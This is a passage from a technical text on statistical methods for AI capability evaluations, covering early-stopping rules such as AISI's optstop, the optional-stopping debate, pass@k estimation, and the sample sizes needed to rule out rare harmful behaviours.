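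The savings were inconsistent. In simulations, choosing questions uniformly at random did about as well as the adaptive rules and sometimes better, even when the method was given the true chance of success on every question. If a rule rarely selects some questions, their answers need large weights, and the evaluator has to make smaller bets to avoid losing the whole stake. The intervals also narrowed more slowly when the new model was very different from the earlier ones. An evaluator looking for a sudden jump in capability should therefore keep choosing a good share of questions at random.

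Moving attempts between tasks midway creates a similar weighting problem, because an unweighted average describes the mix of tasks the evaluator ran rather than the intended mix. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) distinguishes the two. If hard tasks make up 10% of the intended mix but receive half the attempts, each of their results should count 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times and each result from the other tasks 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times.

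Hait also calculates that keeping a separate guarantee for every task takes at least ten times as many attempts as keeping one for the average, if there are ten equally important and equally variable tasks. The separate guarantees are unnecessary when the goal is only to compare two systems' averages. If the claim is "present on any task", an average score isn't enough, but the evaluator can bet on each task separately and average the e-values, as with prompts. They can then move attempts towards the most promising task at any time without reweighting the results.

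## Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

A precision rule ends sampling when the interval around the estimated success rate is narrow enough, wherever that interval lies, whereas the earlier rules stop when the results support a verdict. A precision rule suits an evaluator who wants to know how often a model succeeds but has no particular threshold in mind. Arviv and colleagues used one in their batched benchmark tests. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a method for evaluating software engineering systems, runs a minimum number of attempts, then adds one at a time until the interval is narrow enough or the token budget runs out.

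### How optstop works

AISI built optstop for benchmarks in which a model attempts each of many separate problems, or items, several times. The software tracks precision for each item and for the group, which is all the items in a benchmark for one model under one set of conditions. It stops attempts at an item once that item's interval is narrow enough, and it ends the group's whole run once the group's interval is narrow enough, even if the model hasn't tried some items.

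Both levels use credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. Given the prior and the results, a 97% credible interval (optstop's default) contains the success rate with 97% probability.

For a pass-or-fail item with s successes in n attempts, the probability distribution for the success rate is

Beta(a + s, b + n − s)

Here a and b come from the prior, which is weighted towards the success rate observed so far and approaches a = b = 0.5 as attempts accumulate. Narrowing the interval for a single item takes many attempts. Under the default prior, even ten successes in ten attempts leave an interval about 0.25 wide.

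The group level is a hierarchical model, which assumes that the items differ in difficulty but have something in common:

ηᵢ = μ + σzᵢ

θᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−ηᵢ))

sᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ)

The success rate on item i is θᵢ, and ηᵢ is the same rate expressed as log-odds. The average log-odds across items is μ, σ measures how much items vary, and zᵢ is a standard normal variable. The prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and the prior for σ is exponential with mean 1. The model pulls the estimate for an item with few attempts towards the group average, while an item with many attempts mostly keeps its own rate. At regular intervals, optstop recalculates the credible interval for the average of the θᵢ and applies two rules:

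- **Width:** stop if the interval is narrower than a chosen limit, such as 0.05 (five percentage points).
- **Stabilisation:** stop if the interval has almost ceased to narrow. The software fits a straight line to recent widths and checks that its slope is close to zero and not becoming steeper.

The stabilisation rule is a fallback for groups that would take too many attempts to reach the width limit. An interval can stop shrinking while it is still wide, so this rule doesn't guarantee any particular precision. If neither rule applies, the evaluation uses its full budget.

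A long run of failures also produces a narrow interval close to zero, even if the model would occasionally succeed. As a safeguard, when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by 5 before comparing it with the limit, so a limit of 0.05 becomes 0.01 in practice. It also makes the slope limit five times stricter.

### What the validation found

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass or fail, rubric grades and continuous scores) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had 2,000 planned attempts (ten on each of 200 items), except one in which two items failed to load. The pass-or-fail benchmarks were MATH Level 5, GPQA Diamond and MMLU, on which the models scored about 5%, 50% and 83%. For the other two kinds of score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed writing tasks with a limit of 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens.

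All 2,000 attempts ran in each setting while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of them, and 81% on average. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full-run scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by at most 0.022. Optstop would have skipped fewer attempts with pass-or-fail scoring than with continuous scoring (73% against 95% on average), because a pass or fail carries less information than a continuous score.

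A fixed plan with the same number of attempts would have been about as accurate. On the pass-or-fail benchmarks, the average result from random samples as large as the ones optstop used was within 0.017 of the full-run score. The benefit of optstop is that the evaluator doesn't have to know the right sample size beforehand.

The savings also came partly from leaving items untried. In the setting with the largest saving, optstop stopped after trying 54 of the 200 items once each. If a model could solve exactly one item, an evaluation that stopped there would have a 73% chance of never trying it. The average score would barely change, but the evaluator would miss the capability.

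### The safeguard at low success rates

None of the nine settings triggered the safeguard, because their lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data, with 2,000 attempts at each of four success rates and multipliers of 1, 5, 10 and 50. At the lowest rate (0.65% in the data), optstop with a multiplier of 1, which adds no extra caution, stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With a multiplier of 5, it stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. Multipliers of 10 and 50 used 1,590 to 1,920 attempts for little extra accuracy.

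This shows that the multiplier delays stopping, but Pilditch had raised the trigger to 10% from the default of 1%, so the safeguard was active when the estimate was 2.7%. If optstop compares that same estimate with the trigger, the safeguard would have stayed off at the default setting, and the evaluation could still have stopped after 120 attempts. An evaluator who expects rare successes should raise the trigger or test the default on data with a similar success rate.

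The stabilisation rule has had even less testing. It stopped all nine synthetic evaluations in a separate experiment, but with a slope limit 100 times looser than the default. Under the default settings, it would not have stopped any of the nine main evaluations.

### Why 94% intervals covered the truth 80% of the time

Pilditch also simulated benchmarks whose true average success rate was known. When that average was between 10% and 90%, the 94% credible intervals contained it only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to the limited sample size and the indirect way the model estimates the average. An alternative model had the same problem.

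A more specific explanation that fits the numbers is that the interval describes the average over the items tested, while the simulation compared it with the average over all the items that could have been drawn. Half the variance in the simulated scores came from the choice of items and half from luck on individual attempts. An interval that allows only for luck on attempts is too short by a factor of √2. It extends 1.88/√2 = 1.33 standard deviations either side of the estimate instead of 1.88, so it contains the true average 82% of the time.

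If this is right, the interval may be adequate for a claim about ten specific network attacks but too narrow for a claim about network attacks in general. More attempts at the same ten wouldn't help with the general claim. The simulated benchmarks also had a fixed size, so the 80% figure doesn't include any effect of stopping early.

When the true success rate was exactly zero, coverage was 0%, because the model can't represent a zero rate. To keep the calculation stable, optstop also sets a minimum of about 0.25% on each item's success rate, so the group estimate can't be used to show that a rate is below one in a thousand.

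### Whether a narrow interval settles a dangerous rate

A simpler model than optstop's makes the width rule easy to examine. Suppose the evaluator tests one task and starts with a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the shortest 97% credible interval runs from zero to

u = 1 − 0.03^(1/(n + 1))

This interval becomes narrower than 0.05 after 68 failures and narrower than 0.01 after 348. The next table compares these stopping points with the 44 failures that limit misses to 1% when the dangerous rate is 10%.

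| Failures in a row | 97% interval | Chance of this run at a 10% rate | At a 1% rate | At a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0% to 7.5% | 0.97% | 64% | 96% |
| 68 | 0% to 5.0% | 0.08% | 50% | 93% |
| 348 | 0% to 1.0% | below 0.01% | 3.0% | 71% |

If the dangerous rate is 10%, both widths require more failures than necessary. If it is 1%, the first width is nearly useless, because a dangerous model would reach it half the time, and even the second leaves a 3% chance of missing one. The decision to stop should depend on whether the upper end of the interval lies below the dangerous rate, not on the width alone.

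Waiting for a precise estimate is also a slow way to establish that a capability is present. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, narrowing the interval to a width of 5 percentage points takes about 680 attempts, whereas Wald's test takes 26 on average. The verdict can still be unclear after that, because an interval from 8% to 12.9% is narrow enough to stop but includes success rates on both sides of 10%.

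Precision rules are more useful once an evaluator knows that a capability is present. An evaluator needs the success rate itself to estimate how many attempts an attacker would have to make, or to judge whether a new model is more reliable than the last.

### The Bayesian case for ignoring the stopping rule

Pilditch justifies checking the interval repeatedly by the stopping rule principle, under which evidence doesn't depend on why sampling stopped. Berger and Wolpert's *The Likelihood Principle* (1988) derives this from the likelihood principle, under which all the evidence about an unknown quantity lies in how probable the data are at each of its possible values.

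Suppose an evaluator observes 44 failures followed by a success, and wants to know whether this rules out a 10% success rate. If the plan was to run 45 attempts, the p-value is the chance of at most one success, which is 5.2%. If the plan was to continue until the first success, the p-value is the chance of at least 44 failures before that success, which is 0.97%. At a 1% significance threshold, the evaluator could declare the capability absent under the second plan but not under the first, even though the results are the same.

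A Bayesian gets the same answer under either plan, because the probability of the data is proportional to p(1 − p)⁴⁴ in both cases. The constant of proportionality is 45 under the first plan, because the success could occupy any of 45 positions, and 1 under the second. These constants don't depend on p, so they cancel when the evaluator compares success rates. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* makes the same point about stopping when a p-value crosses its threshold. That rule makes certain results more likely under both hypotheses, so the ratio of a result's probabilities under the two hypotheses stays the same.

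Berger and Wolpert use a story to show how strange it can look when a result's significance depends on when the scientist planned to stop. A scientist has 100 measurements whose average is 2 standard errors from zero, which is normally significant. The scientist then admits that they would have taken another 100 if the result had not been significant. This raises the threshold to 2.18, so the result is no longer significant. After the second 100, the average is 2.2 standard errors from zero, which is above that threshold, but significance now depends on whether the scientist's grant will be renewed, because the money would have paid for a third 100.

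### The frequentist reply

Mayo (2025), in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)*, objects that frequentists need to consider only the procedure the researcher followed ("QRPs" are questionable research practices). A researcher who planned 100 measurements and stopped at 100 can report the ordinary p-value, whatever they might have been tempted to do after a worse result. This is a good answer if the researcher wrote the plan down, but otherwise someone still has to guess what the procedure was.

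Mayo's main argument is that the probability of the data at each success rate doesn't show how easily the method could have produced a misleading result. Peter Armitage pointed out in 1962 that sampling until the average is two standard errors from zero can mislead Bayesians too. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval then always excludes zero, even when zero is the true value. Berger and Wolpert accept this but reply that a researcher who thinks the value might be exactly zero should give zero its own prior probability. For example, if half the prior probability is on zero and the rest follows a normal distribution with variance 10, the probability of zero is still 78% after 10,000 measurements with variance 1 have an average three standard errors from zero.

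That reply depends on the researcher choosing a prior they believe. De Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, tested this by simulation. When they drew the true effect from the prior, the final odds were right on average, even if sampling stopped as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1. Among experiments that ended with odds of 10 to 1, the favoured hypothesis was true about ten times as often as the other. When they fixed the true effect at one plausible value, the odds were slightly wrong with a fixed sample size and much further off with optional stopping.

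They also point out that some standard priors depend on the stopping rule, including Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians often use for success rates they know little about. When the number of attempts is fixed, this prior makes a rate within one percentage point of 0% or 100% ten times as likely as a rate between 49% and 51%. Most of the Bayesians de Heide and Grünwald asked were willing to use the prior but not to bet at those odds.

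The same concern applies to optstop. Its group-level prior puts about 95% of the probability on success rates between 5% and 95%, which few people would believe about a difficult cyberattack. The item-level prior changes with the results, and Pilditch acknowledges that the stopping rule principle doesn't strictly cover it, though the prior's influence fades as the number of attempts increases.

Stopping on precision is less harmful than stopping as soon as a result looks favourable, but it can still distort an evaluation with few successes. In the uniform-prior model, the 0.05 limit ends sampling after 68 attempts with no successes or 104 with one, so evaluations that happen to see few successes stop first. If the true success rate is 5.1%, at least 4.4% of evaluations end at one of these two points with a 97% interval that excludes the true rate, when only 3% should.

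The choice between the two views depends on what the evaluator has to report. A Bayesian interval can describe what someone with a particular prior should believe, but it doesn't by itself limit how often verdicts are wrong. The likelihood ratio in the running example serves both purposes, since it updates the odds that the capability is present and is also an e-value. An evaluator who wants an interval with a similar guarantee can use a confidence sequence.

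### From past runs to live stopping

AISI recommends introducing optstop in three stages. First, the evaluator applies it to completed evaluations and compares the shortened results with the full ones. Next, the evaluator runs a new evaluation in shadow mode, where every planned attempt still runs and optstop only records when it would have stopped. If the results are satisfactory, the evaluator then lets optstop stop evaluations as they run.

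Shadow mode uses as much compute as a full evaluation, but it preserves all the data and tests the rule under real conditions. It can also slightly overstate the saving. In one of Pilditch's tests, shadow mode indicated a stop after 247 attempts, but a live run ended after 259 because some attempts were already in progress. Twelve extra attempts add little compute on a question-answering benchmark, but at 100 million tokens each, they could use 1.2 billion.

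The items must also appear in random order, or an evaluation that begins with the easy ones may stop before reaching the hard ones. Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, can shuffle them but doesn't do so by default. According to AISI's *Early Stopping*, Inspect checks before each attempt whether to skip it, and its log lists each skipped attempt and can include the reason. The page suggests skipping an item's remaining attempts after consistently correct or incorrect answers. That is risky when looking for a dangerous capability, since a few failures in a row are common even when the success rate is high enough to be dangerous.

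Close agreement between a shortened run and a full one is weak evidence that a stopping rule works if the model never succeeded in either. In the running example, stopping after 27 failures gives the same estimate as 81 failures in 81 attempts, but a rule that stops there would break the 1% limit on misses. A better test is to take completed runs of a model that succeeds occasionally, replay the attempts in many random orders, and count how often the rule stops before the first success. The evaluator should then fix the settings before testing the new model, because choosing a width limit after seeing the new model's shadow results would be another form of peeking.

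## Stopping rules for pass@k

A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts may still be dangerous if an attacker can run it 100 times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts at a task are independent and share the same success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because the attacker is stopped only if all k attempts fail. A 1% success rate gives a pass@100 of 63%, and a 10% rate gives a pass@12 of 72%.

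### When an attacker can retry

Pass@k is the right measure if the attacker can retry and can recognise a success. An attacker who can't recognise a success can lose most of the benefit of retrying. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of OpenAI's Codex on 164 programming problems. The model solved 37.7% with one program per problem, and 77.5% with 100 programs per problem and tests to find one that worked. When the program was instead chosen from the 100 by the highest average probability the model gave it, without tests, the model solved only 44.5%.

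Computer intruders usually know when they have succeeded. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that gaining unauthorised access or decrypting a secret is itself proof of success. Whether an intruder can retry depends on the target. Someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can restart from the same state as often as they like. If a login page locks accounts after several failures, earlier attempts affect later ones, and for such targets Wei and colleagues set k to 1.

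Some harms require a model to succeed every time. Pass^k measures the probability that all k attempts succeed, and it can be far lower than pass@k. On the accounting tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69% on pass@1, 87% on pass@8 and 44% on pass^8.

The value of k, like the token cap, should depend on what the attacker can afford. Wei and colleagues list values of 10 in the British and American institutes' tests of OpenAI's o1, 12 in OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AISI paid about $10 for an average run, and at that price 30 attempts cost about $300, so a claim about well-funded attackers needs a larger k.

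The best sampling settings also depend on k. For one small model, Chen and colleagues got the highest pass@1 with a temperature of 0.2 and the highest pass@100 with 0.8. A higher temperature makes the model's attempts more varied, which helps when only one of many has to succeed. An evaluator who uses the best settings for a single attempt may therefore underestimate pass@k for larger k.

### The standard estimator

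Suppose c of n attempts succeed. The obvious estimate of pass@k replaces p in the formula with c/n, but it is too low on average. The standard unbiased estimator, which Chen and colleagues introduced, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This is the fraction of k-attempt subsets of the n attempts that contain at least one success. It is defined only when n is at least k, because otherwise no subset of size k exists.

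OpenAI computed pass@12 for o3 and o4-mini from 16 attempts. With two successes in 16, the unbiased estimator gives 1 − 91/1,820 = 95%, while substituting 2/16 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^12 gives 80%. The unbiased estimator gives 0% with no successes and 75% with one, so one lucky attempt can move the estimate by 75 points.

Because pass@k rises with the success rate p, a confidence interval for p can be converted directly into one for pass@k. One success in 16 attempts gives a 95% interval of 0.16% to 30% for p, and hence 2% to 99% for pass@12. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends 2k to 4k attempts per task for a stable estimate, but that advice is for averages over whole benchmarks. For MBPP, a set of 974 coding tasks, the worst-case margin of error was 1.4 to 2 points. The margin for a single task would be about 31 times wider.

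*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives an exact formula for the estimator's variance, but the formula requires the true success rate. If every attempt fails, using the observed rate of 0% gives a standard error of zero, which is as misleading as the zero-width normal interval after 27 failures.

### From a threshold to a number of attempts

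To rule out a pass@k of q or higher, the evaluator needs enough failures that a model with that pass@k would rarely produce them. Such a model fails k times in a row with probability 1 − q, and n times in a row with probability (1 − q)^(n/k). Keeping this at or below the permitted miss probability β requires

n ≥ k · ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − q))

For q = 50% and β = 5%, this is about 4.3 times k. The table gives the number of failures in a row needed when k is 100.

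| Pass@100 to rule out | Equivalent success rate | Failures for a 5% chance of a miss | Failures for a 1% chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11% | 2,844 | 4,371 |
| 50% | 0.69% | 433 | 665 |
| 90% | 2.28% | 131 | 200 |

Running k attempts, as the attacker would, is not enough to show that a capability is absent, even if all of them fail. A model with a pass@k of 50% fails all k attempts half the time. At 95% confidence, k failures rule out only a pass@k above 95%. If twice as many attempts all fail, that limit drops to 78%, and if ten times as many all fail, it drops to 26%.

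The evaluator therefore has to run several times as many attempts as the attacker. At AISI's average price, 433 attempts would cost about $4,330, compared with $1,000 for the attacker's 100. The evaluation is cheaper if the model is dangerous and one verified success is enough for a verdict of "present". If the model's pass@100 is exactly 50%, an evaluator who stops at the first success or after 433 failures runs 138 attempts on average.

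However, one success doesn't show that pass@100 is at least 50%. A model with a pass@100 of 10% would succeed at least once in 433 attempts 37% of the time. An evaluator who regards 10% as tolerable needs a plan that limits both false positives and false negatives. With both limits at 5%, the smallest fixed plan takes 1,121 attempts and requires at least four successes to conclude "present".

The evaluator doesn't need a new kind of test for this. They can convert the tolerable and dangerous values of pass@k into success rates using

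p = 1 − (1 − pass@k)^(1/k)

and then use any of the earlier stopping rules. The running example's rates of 1% and 10% are equivalent to pass@12 values of 11% and 72%, so its 81-attempt plan, Wald's test and the futility boundaries all apply to pass@12 unchanged. This also shows how limited the example's verdict is. If the attacker has 12 tries, "absent" rules out only a 72% chance of a successful attack.

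### What stopping at a success does to the estimate

An evaluator who stops at the first success gets a valid verdict, but the raw success rate is misleading, which is 1/N if the success comes on attempt N. Suppose the true rate is 10%. One evaluation in ten succeeds on the first attempt and records a rate of 100%, which contributes 10 percentage points to the average recorded rate. Another 9% succeed on the second attempt and record 50%, which adds 4.5 points. Later successes raise the average to 25.6%. At a true rate of 1%, the average is 4.7%.

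The bias arises because the last attempt is always a success. The remedy is to leave that attempt out. If the evaluator stops at the r-th success, on attempt N, the unbiased estimate is

(r − 1) / (N − 1)

for r of at least 2. With r = 1, the numerator is zero however quickly the success came. Statisticians call this scheme inverse binomial sampling. According to *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008), J. B. S. Haldane first discussed it in 1945, and no other unbiased estimator has a lower variance at any success rate.

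The next table compares the two estimates for a true success rate of 10%. The average number of attempts is r/p.

| Stop at | Average attempts | Average of r/N | Average of (r − 1)/(N − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success | 10 | 25.6% | – |
| Second success | 20 | 16.5% | 10% |
| Third success | 30 | 13.9% | 10% |

If the third success comes on attempt 21, for example, the raw proportion is 3/21 = 14.3% and the unbiased estimate is 2/20 = 10%. The unbiased estimate can still be far from the true rate in any one evaluation. When the success rate is low and sampling stops at r successes, the estimate's standard deviation is about 1/√(r − 2) times the true rate. That is about as large as the true rate with three successes and about a third of it with twelve.

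Most evaluators can't wait indefinitely for the r-th success. *A Theory of Truncated Inverse Sampling* (2008) studies plans that stop at the r-th success or at a maximum number of attempts, whichever comes first. The 81-attempt plan works this way if the evaluator stops at the third success. The unbiased estimate of the success rate is then 2/(N − 1) if the third success comes on attempt N, and the proportion of successes if all 81 attempts produce fewer than three.

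The same correction works for pass@k. The evaluator drops the final success and applies the standard estimator to the remaining N − 1 attempts. If there were fewer than k failures, the estimate is 100%. For example, if the third success comes on attempt 30, the estimated pass@12 is 80% using all 30 attempts and 67% using only the first 29.

### Several tasks of unequal difficulty

For a suite of tasks, the evaluator has to compute pass@k for each task and then average. Averaging the success rates first overstates pass@k whenever the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always solves one of ten tasks and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 10%, which the formula turns into a pass@12 of 72%, but the correct figure is 10% because extra attempts never solve the other nine tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give the same warning.

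Even the correct average can't support a claim that the capability is absent on every task. That claim requires the full number of failures on each task. Ruling out a pass@100 of 50% on each of ten tasks, for example, requires 433 failures per task, or 4,330 attempts in total.

If the goal is to estimate the average pass@k, equal numbers of attempts on every task are wasteful. A task with a 25% success rate and one with a 75% rate both have a pass@100 of practically 100%, so measuring either rate precisely adds nothing. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that the best number of attempts for a simple estimator is proportional to

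√(p · (1 − p)^(2k − 1))

Tasks with a per-attempt success rate of 1/(2k) should get the most attempts. For k = 100, this is 0.5%, and a task at that rate should get about 32 times as many attempts as one with a 5% rate.

The evaluator doesn't know these rates in advance, so Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. In simulations, this rule helped most when a few tasks were very hard and the rest were easy. It made little difference when most tasks were hard, because nearly all of them needed the extra attempts. On real benchmarks, they found it difficult to isolate the rule's benefit.

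Sampling the hardest tasks first usually means leaving a task just after a success, so the raw success rates are biased upward, as described above. The rule also keeps sampling tasks the model can never solve. This may be a poor use of compute for estimating a pass@k average, but a verdict of "absent" requires the most attempts on those tasks.

### Predicting pass@k from fewer than k attempts

When k is in the thousands, running even k attempts per task may be too expensive. The alternative is to extrapolate from a smaller sample. A common method, log-log regression, plots the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k and extends a straight line through the points. Kazdan and colleagues identify four flaws:

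- The points are not independent, because the evaluator computes them all from the same attempts.
- Some points are much noisier than others. With ten attempts and a 10% success rate, the standard deviation is 9 points for pass@1 and 48 points for pass@10.
- Some benchmarks may not follow a straight line at all.
- Where a straight line does fit, it may do so only at large k, beyond the range the evaluator has sampled.

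A rising straight line also has no ceiling, and the regression often predicted pass rates above 100%.

Kazdan and colleagues instead model how difficulty varies between tasks. They assume that each task's success rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0% and 100% with two parameters, a and b. The number of successes on a task then follows a beta-binomial distribution. They choose the a and b that make the observed counts most probable, and predict

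pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. If a = b = 1, for instance, every success rate is equally likely and pass@k is k/(k + 1). The fit can use different numbers of attempts on different tasks. It also remains valid when the hardest tasks come first, because the choice of the next task depends only on results the evaluator has already seen.

To test the method, they used existing records of 10,000 attempts on each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems covered programming contests, mathematics and getting models to comply with harmful requests. They gave each method a small part of the data and compared its predictions, for k from 10 to 1,000, with the results from all 10,000 attempts. The new method came closest across models and datasets. For some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was less than about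 a third of theirs. An earlier method, which also used a beta distribution but first sorted the observed rates into bins, consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

They report exact errors for a simulation with 64 tasks, 256 attempts in total and k = 1,000. The table converts the mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Method | Equal attempts per task | Hardest tasks first |
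|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Earlier binned method | 17 | 5 |

This was a favourable test, since the simulated success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which is itself a beta distribution.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n attempts per task generally can't determine pass@k for k above n, even with an unlimited number of tasks. For example, tasks with success rates of 1 in 500 and 1 in 50,000 both nearly always fail 16 times in a row, but their pass@1,000 values are 86% and 2%. Using 10,000-attempt records for Llama 3 70B on mathematics problems, Singh and Singh calculated that 16 attempts per problem could only establish that between 0.003% and 7.6% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.1% and 3.2%.

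The beta-binomial fit gives a single figure instead of a range, and that figure can be badly wrong. For the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the fit predicted that 0.001% of the problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Singh and Singh estimate about 0.2%, and even the low end of their interval is more than 85 times the prediction. Nearly all of the remaining failure came from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. In Singh and Singh's other three cases (two models on mathematics problems and one on programming contests), the fit predicted too many unsolved problems.

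A mixture of several beta distributions is more flexible than a single one. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits such mixtures and adds confidence intervals. In a test on 30 competition mathematics problems, the 95% intervals for pass@60, computed from five attempts per problem, contained the result from 80 attempts per problem for all 20 models, but they were 25 to 30 percentage points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend the standard estimator once each task has at least k attempts.

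These forecasts help with planning, such as estimating how many attempts a new suite will need, but they are weak evidence that a capability is absent. If a model has never solved a particular task, such as a network attack, the forecast for that task depends mostly on how difficult the other tasks were, and those tasks may have little in common with it.

### Tasks a model can never solve

The beta-binomial method assumes that every task has a success rate above zero, so its predicted pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, whatever the data. Kazdan and colleagues show the problem with a simulated suite in which half the tasks have a 30% success rate and half are impossible. The true pass@k cannot exceed 50%, but the method overestimates it when every task gets the same number of attempts, because it can't distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. Sampling the hardest tasks first reduced the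 error quickly. They also tried a version of the method that allows some tasks to have a success rate of exactly zero.

In the programming contest records that Singh and Singh examined, 87 of 140 tasks had no success in 10,000 attempts. At 95% confidence, 10,000 failures still allow a pass@1,000 of up to 26% on any one of those tasks. The estimated share of all tasks unsolved after 1,000 attempts was 71% when those 87 tasks' success rates were treated as exactly zero, and 68% when they were treated as very low.

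### When attempts affect each other

The formula for pass@k also assumes independent attempts. *ThunderSync* (2026) describes a suitable protocol, in which each attempt resets the environment and the agent's history and receives no feedback from earlier attempts.

Real attackers can learn from failure. In one method Wei and colleagues tested, the model reads its last failed run and rewrites its own prompt before trying again. They found that an attacker with eight hours on one high-end processor and no outside help could improve an agent's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% over its starting score. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods from their predictions.

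Even slow learning between attempts can make pass@k far too low. Suppose a model succeeds on 1% of first attempts and gains one percentage point with each retry. Fresh attempts would give a pass@12 of 11%, but an attacker who lets the model learn over 12 attempts would succeed 56% of the time. Pass@k can also be too high if the target adds defences after each failure, because later attempts are then less likely to succeed.

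The evaluator can avoid assuming that attempts are independent by treating a whole campaign of k linked attempts as a single trial. Each campaign starts from a fresh copy of the target, and the model keeps its notes from one attempt to the next. A model whose campaigns succeed half the time fails five in a row 3.1% of the time, so five failed campaigns rule out a 50% success rate with a miss probability below 5%. For k = 100, that takes 500 attempts, compared with 433 if attempts are assumed independent. The extra 67 come only from rounding up to whole campaigns, and they are worth running to test what the attacker would actually do. However, the attempts within a campaign have to run one after another, so the evaluation may take much longer.

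## Ruling out rare behaviours

Popular models answer so many queries that even a tiny failure rate matters. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million harmful answer would appear about 2,500 times a day. To rule out a rate that low, an evaluator needs either a huge number of attempts or a way to make failures easier to find.

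### What a clean run shows

If a behaviour occurs at rate p, the chance that n independent attempts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is approximately

p = 3/n

If a behaviour never appears in n independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Three hundred clean attempts therefore rule out a rate of 1% or higher. Ruling out one in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean attempts by the exact formula, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

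A single occurrence raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, an evaluator therefore needs about 47,400 attempts in total if the behaviour has occurred once, and about 63,000 if it has occurred twice.

Sample sizes like these are realistic for short answers but not for long cyberattacks. At AISI's average price of $10 per attempt, 29,956 attempts would cost about $300,000.

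The limit also applies only to the prompts the evaluator sampled. If all 29,956 attempts use the same prompt, they provide no evidence about any other. If each uses a different prompt, they limit the average failure rate over the population the prompts came from, but one prompt in 20,000 could still fail every time.

### Sampling until the limit looks acceptable

Suppose the dangerous rate is one in 10,000 and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a miss. They plan 29,956 attempts, see one occurrence, and continue to 47,400 to bring the limit back down. If a second occurrence appears, they continue to 63,000. Trying the three sample sizes in turn gives a dangerous model three chances to pass. At exactly the dangerous rate, its chance of passing is

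5.0% + 2.6% + 1.8% = 9.4%

The first term is the chance of no occurrences by attempt 29,956. The second is the chance of one occurrence by then and no more by 47,400, and the third is the chance of passing only at 63,000. With no limit on the number of attempts, a model at exactly the dangerous rate would eventually pass. This is the same peeking problem as before, except that the error is now to miss a dangerous model.

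The remedy is to divide the 5% among the possible stopping points before sampling, as a beta-spending function does. The table shows one such plan.

| Occurrences so far | Declare "absent" at attempt | Chance of a miss at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36,900 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 55,100 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 72,100 | 1.0% |

After a third occurrence, the evaluator stops and reports "not ruled out". A run with no occurrences has to be 23% longer than under the rule of three, but one or two occurrences no longer prevent a verdict of "absent". A model with a tolerable rate of one in 100,000 gets that verdict 97% of the time, compared with 74% under a plan that allows no occurrences in 29,956 attempts. Evaluating such a model takes about 44,000 attempts on average, whereas a fixed plan that allows two occurrences always takes about 63,000.

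An evaluator who doesn't want to set a maximum can instead bet against the dangerous rate, as in the earlier section on anytime-valid tests. If the bet is designed for a true rate of one in 100,000, the evaluator can conclude "absent" after 33,285 attempts without the behaviour, with the same 5% limit on misses. Each occurrence raises the number of attempts needed by about 25,600.

### Sequential surveillance of vaccines

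Regulators face a similar problem after approving a vaccine, because clinical trials are too small to reveal very rare side effects. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink checks electronic health records for them every week. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the Datalink's designers chose sequential probability ratio tests to account for these repeated checks.

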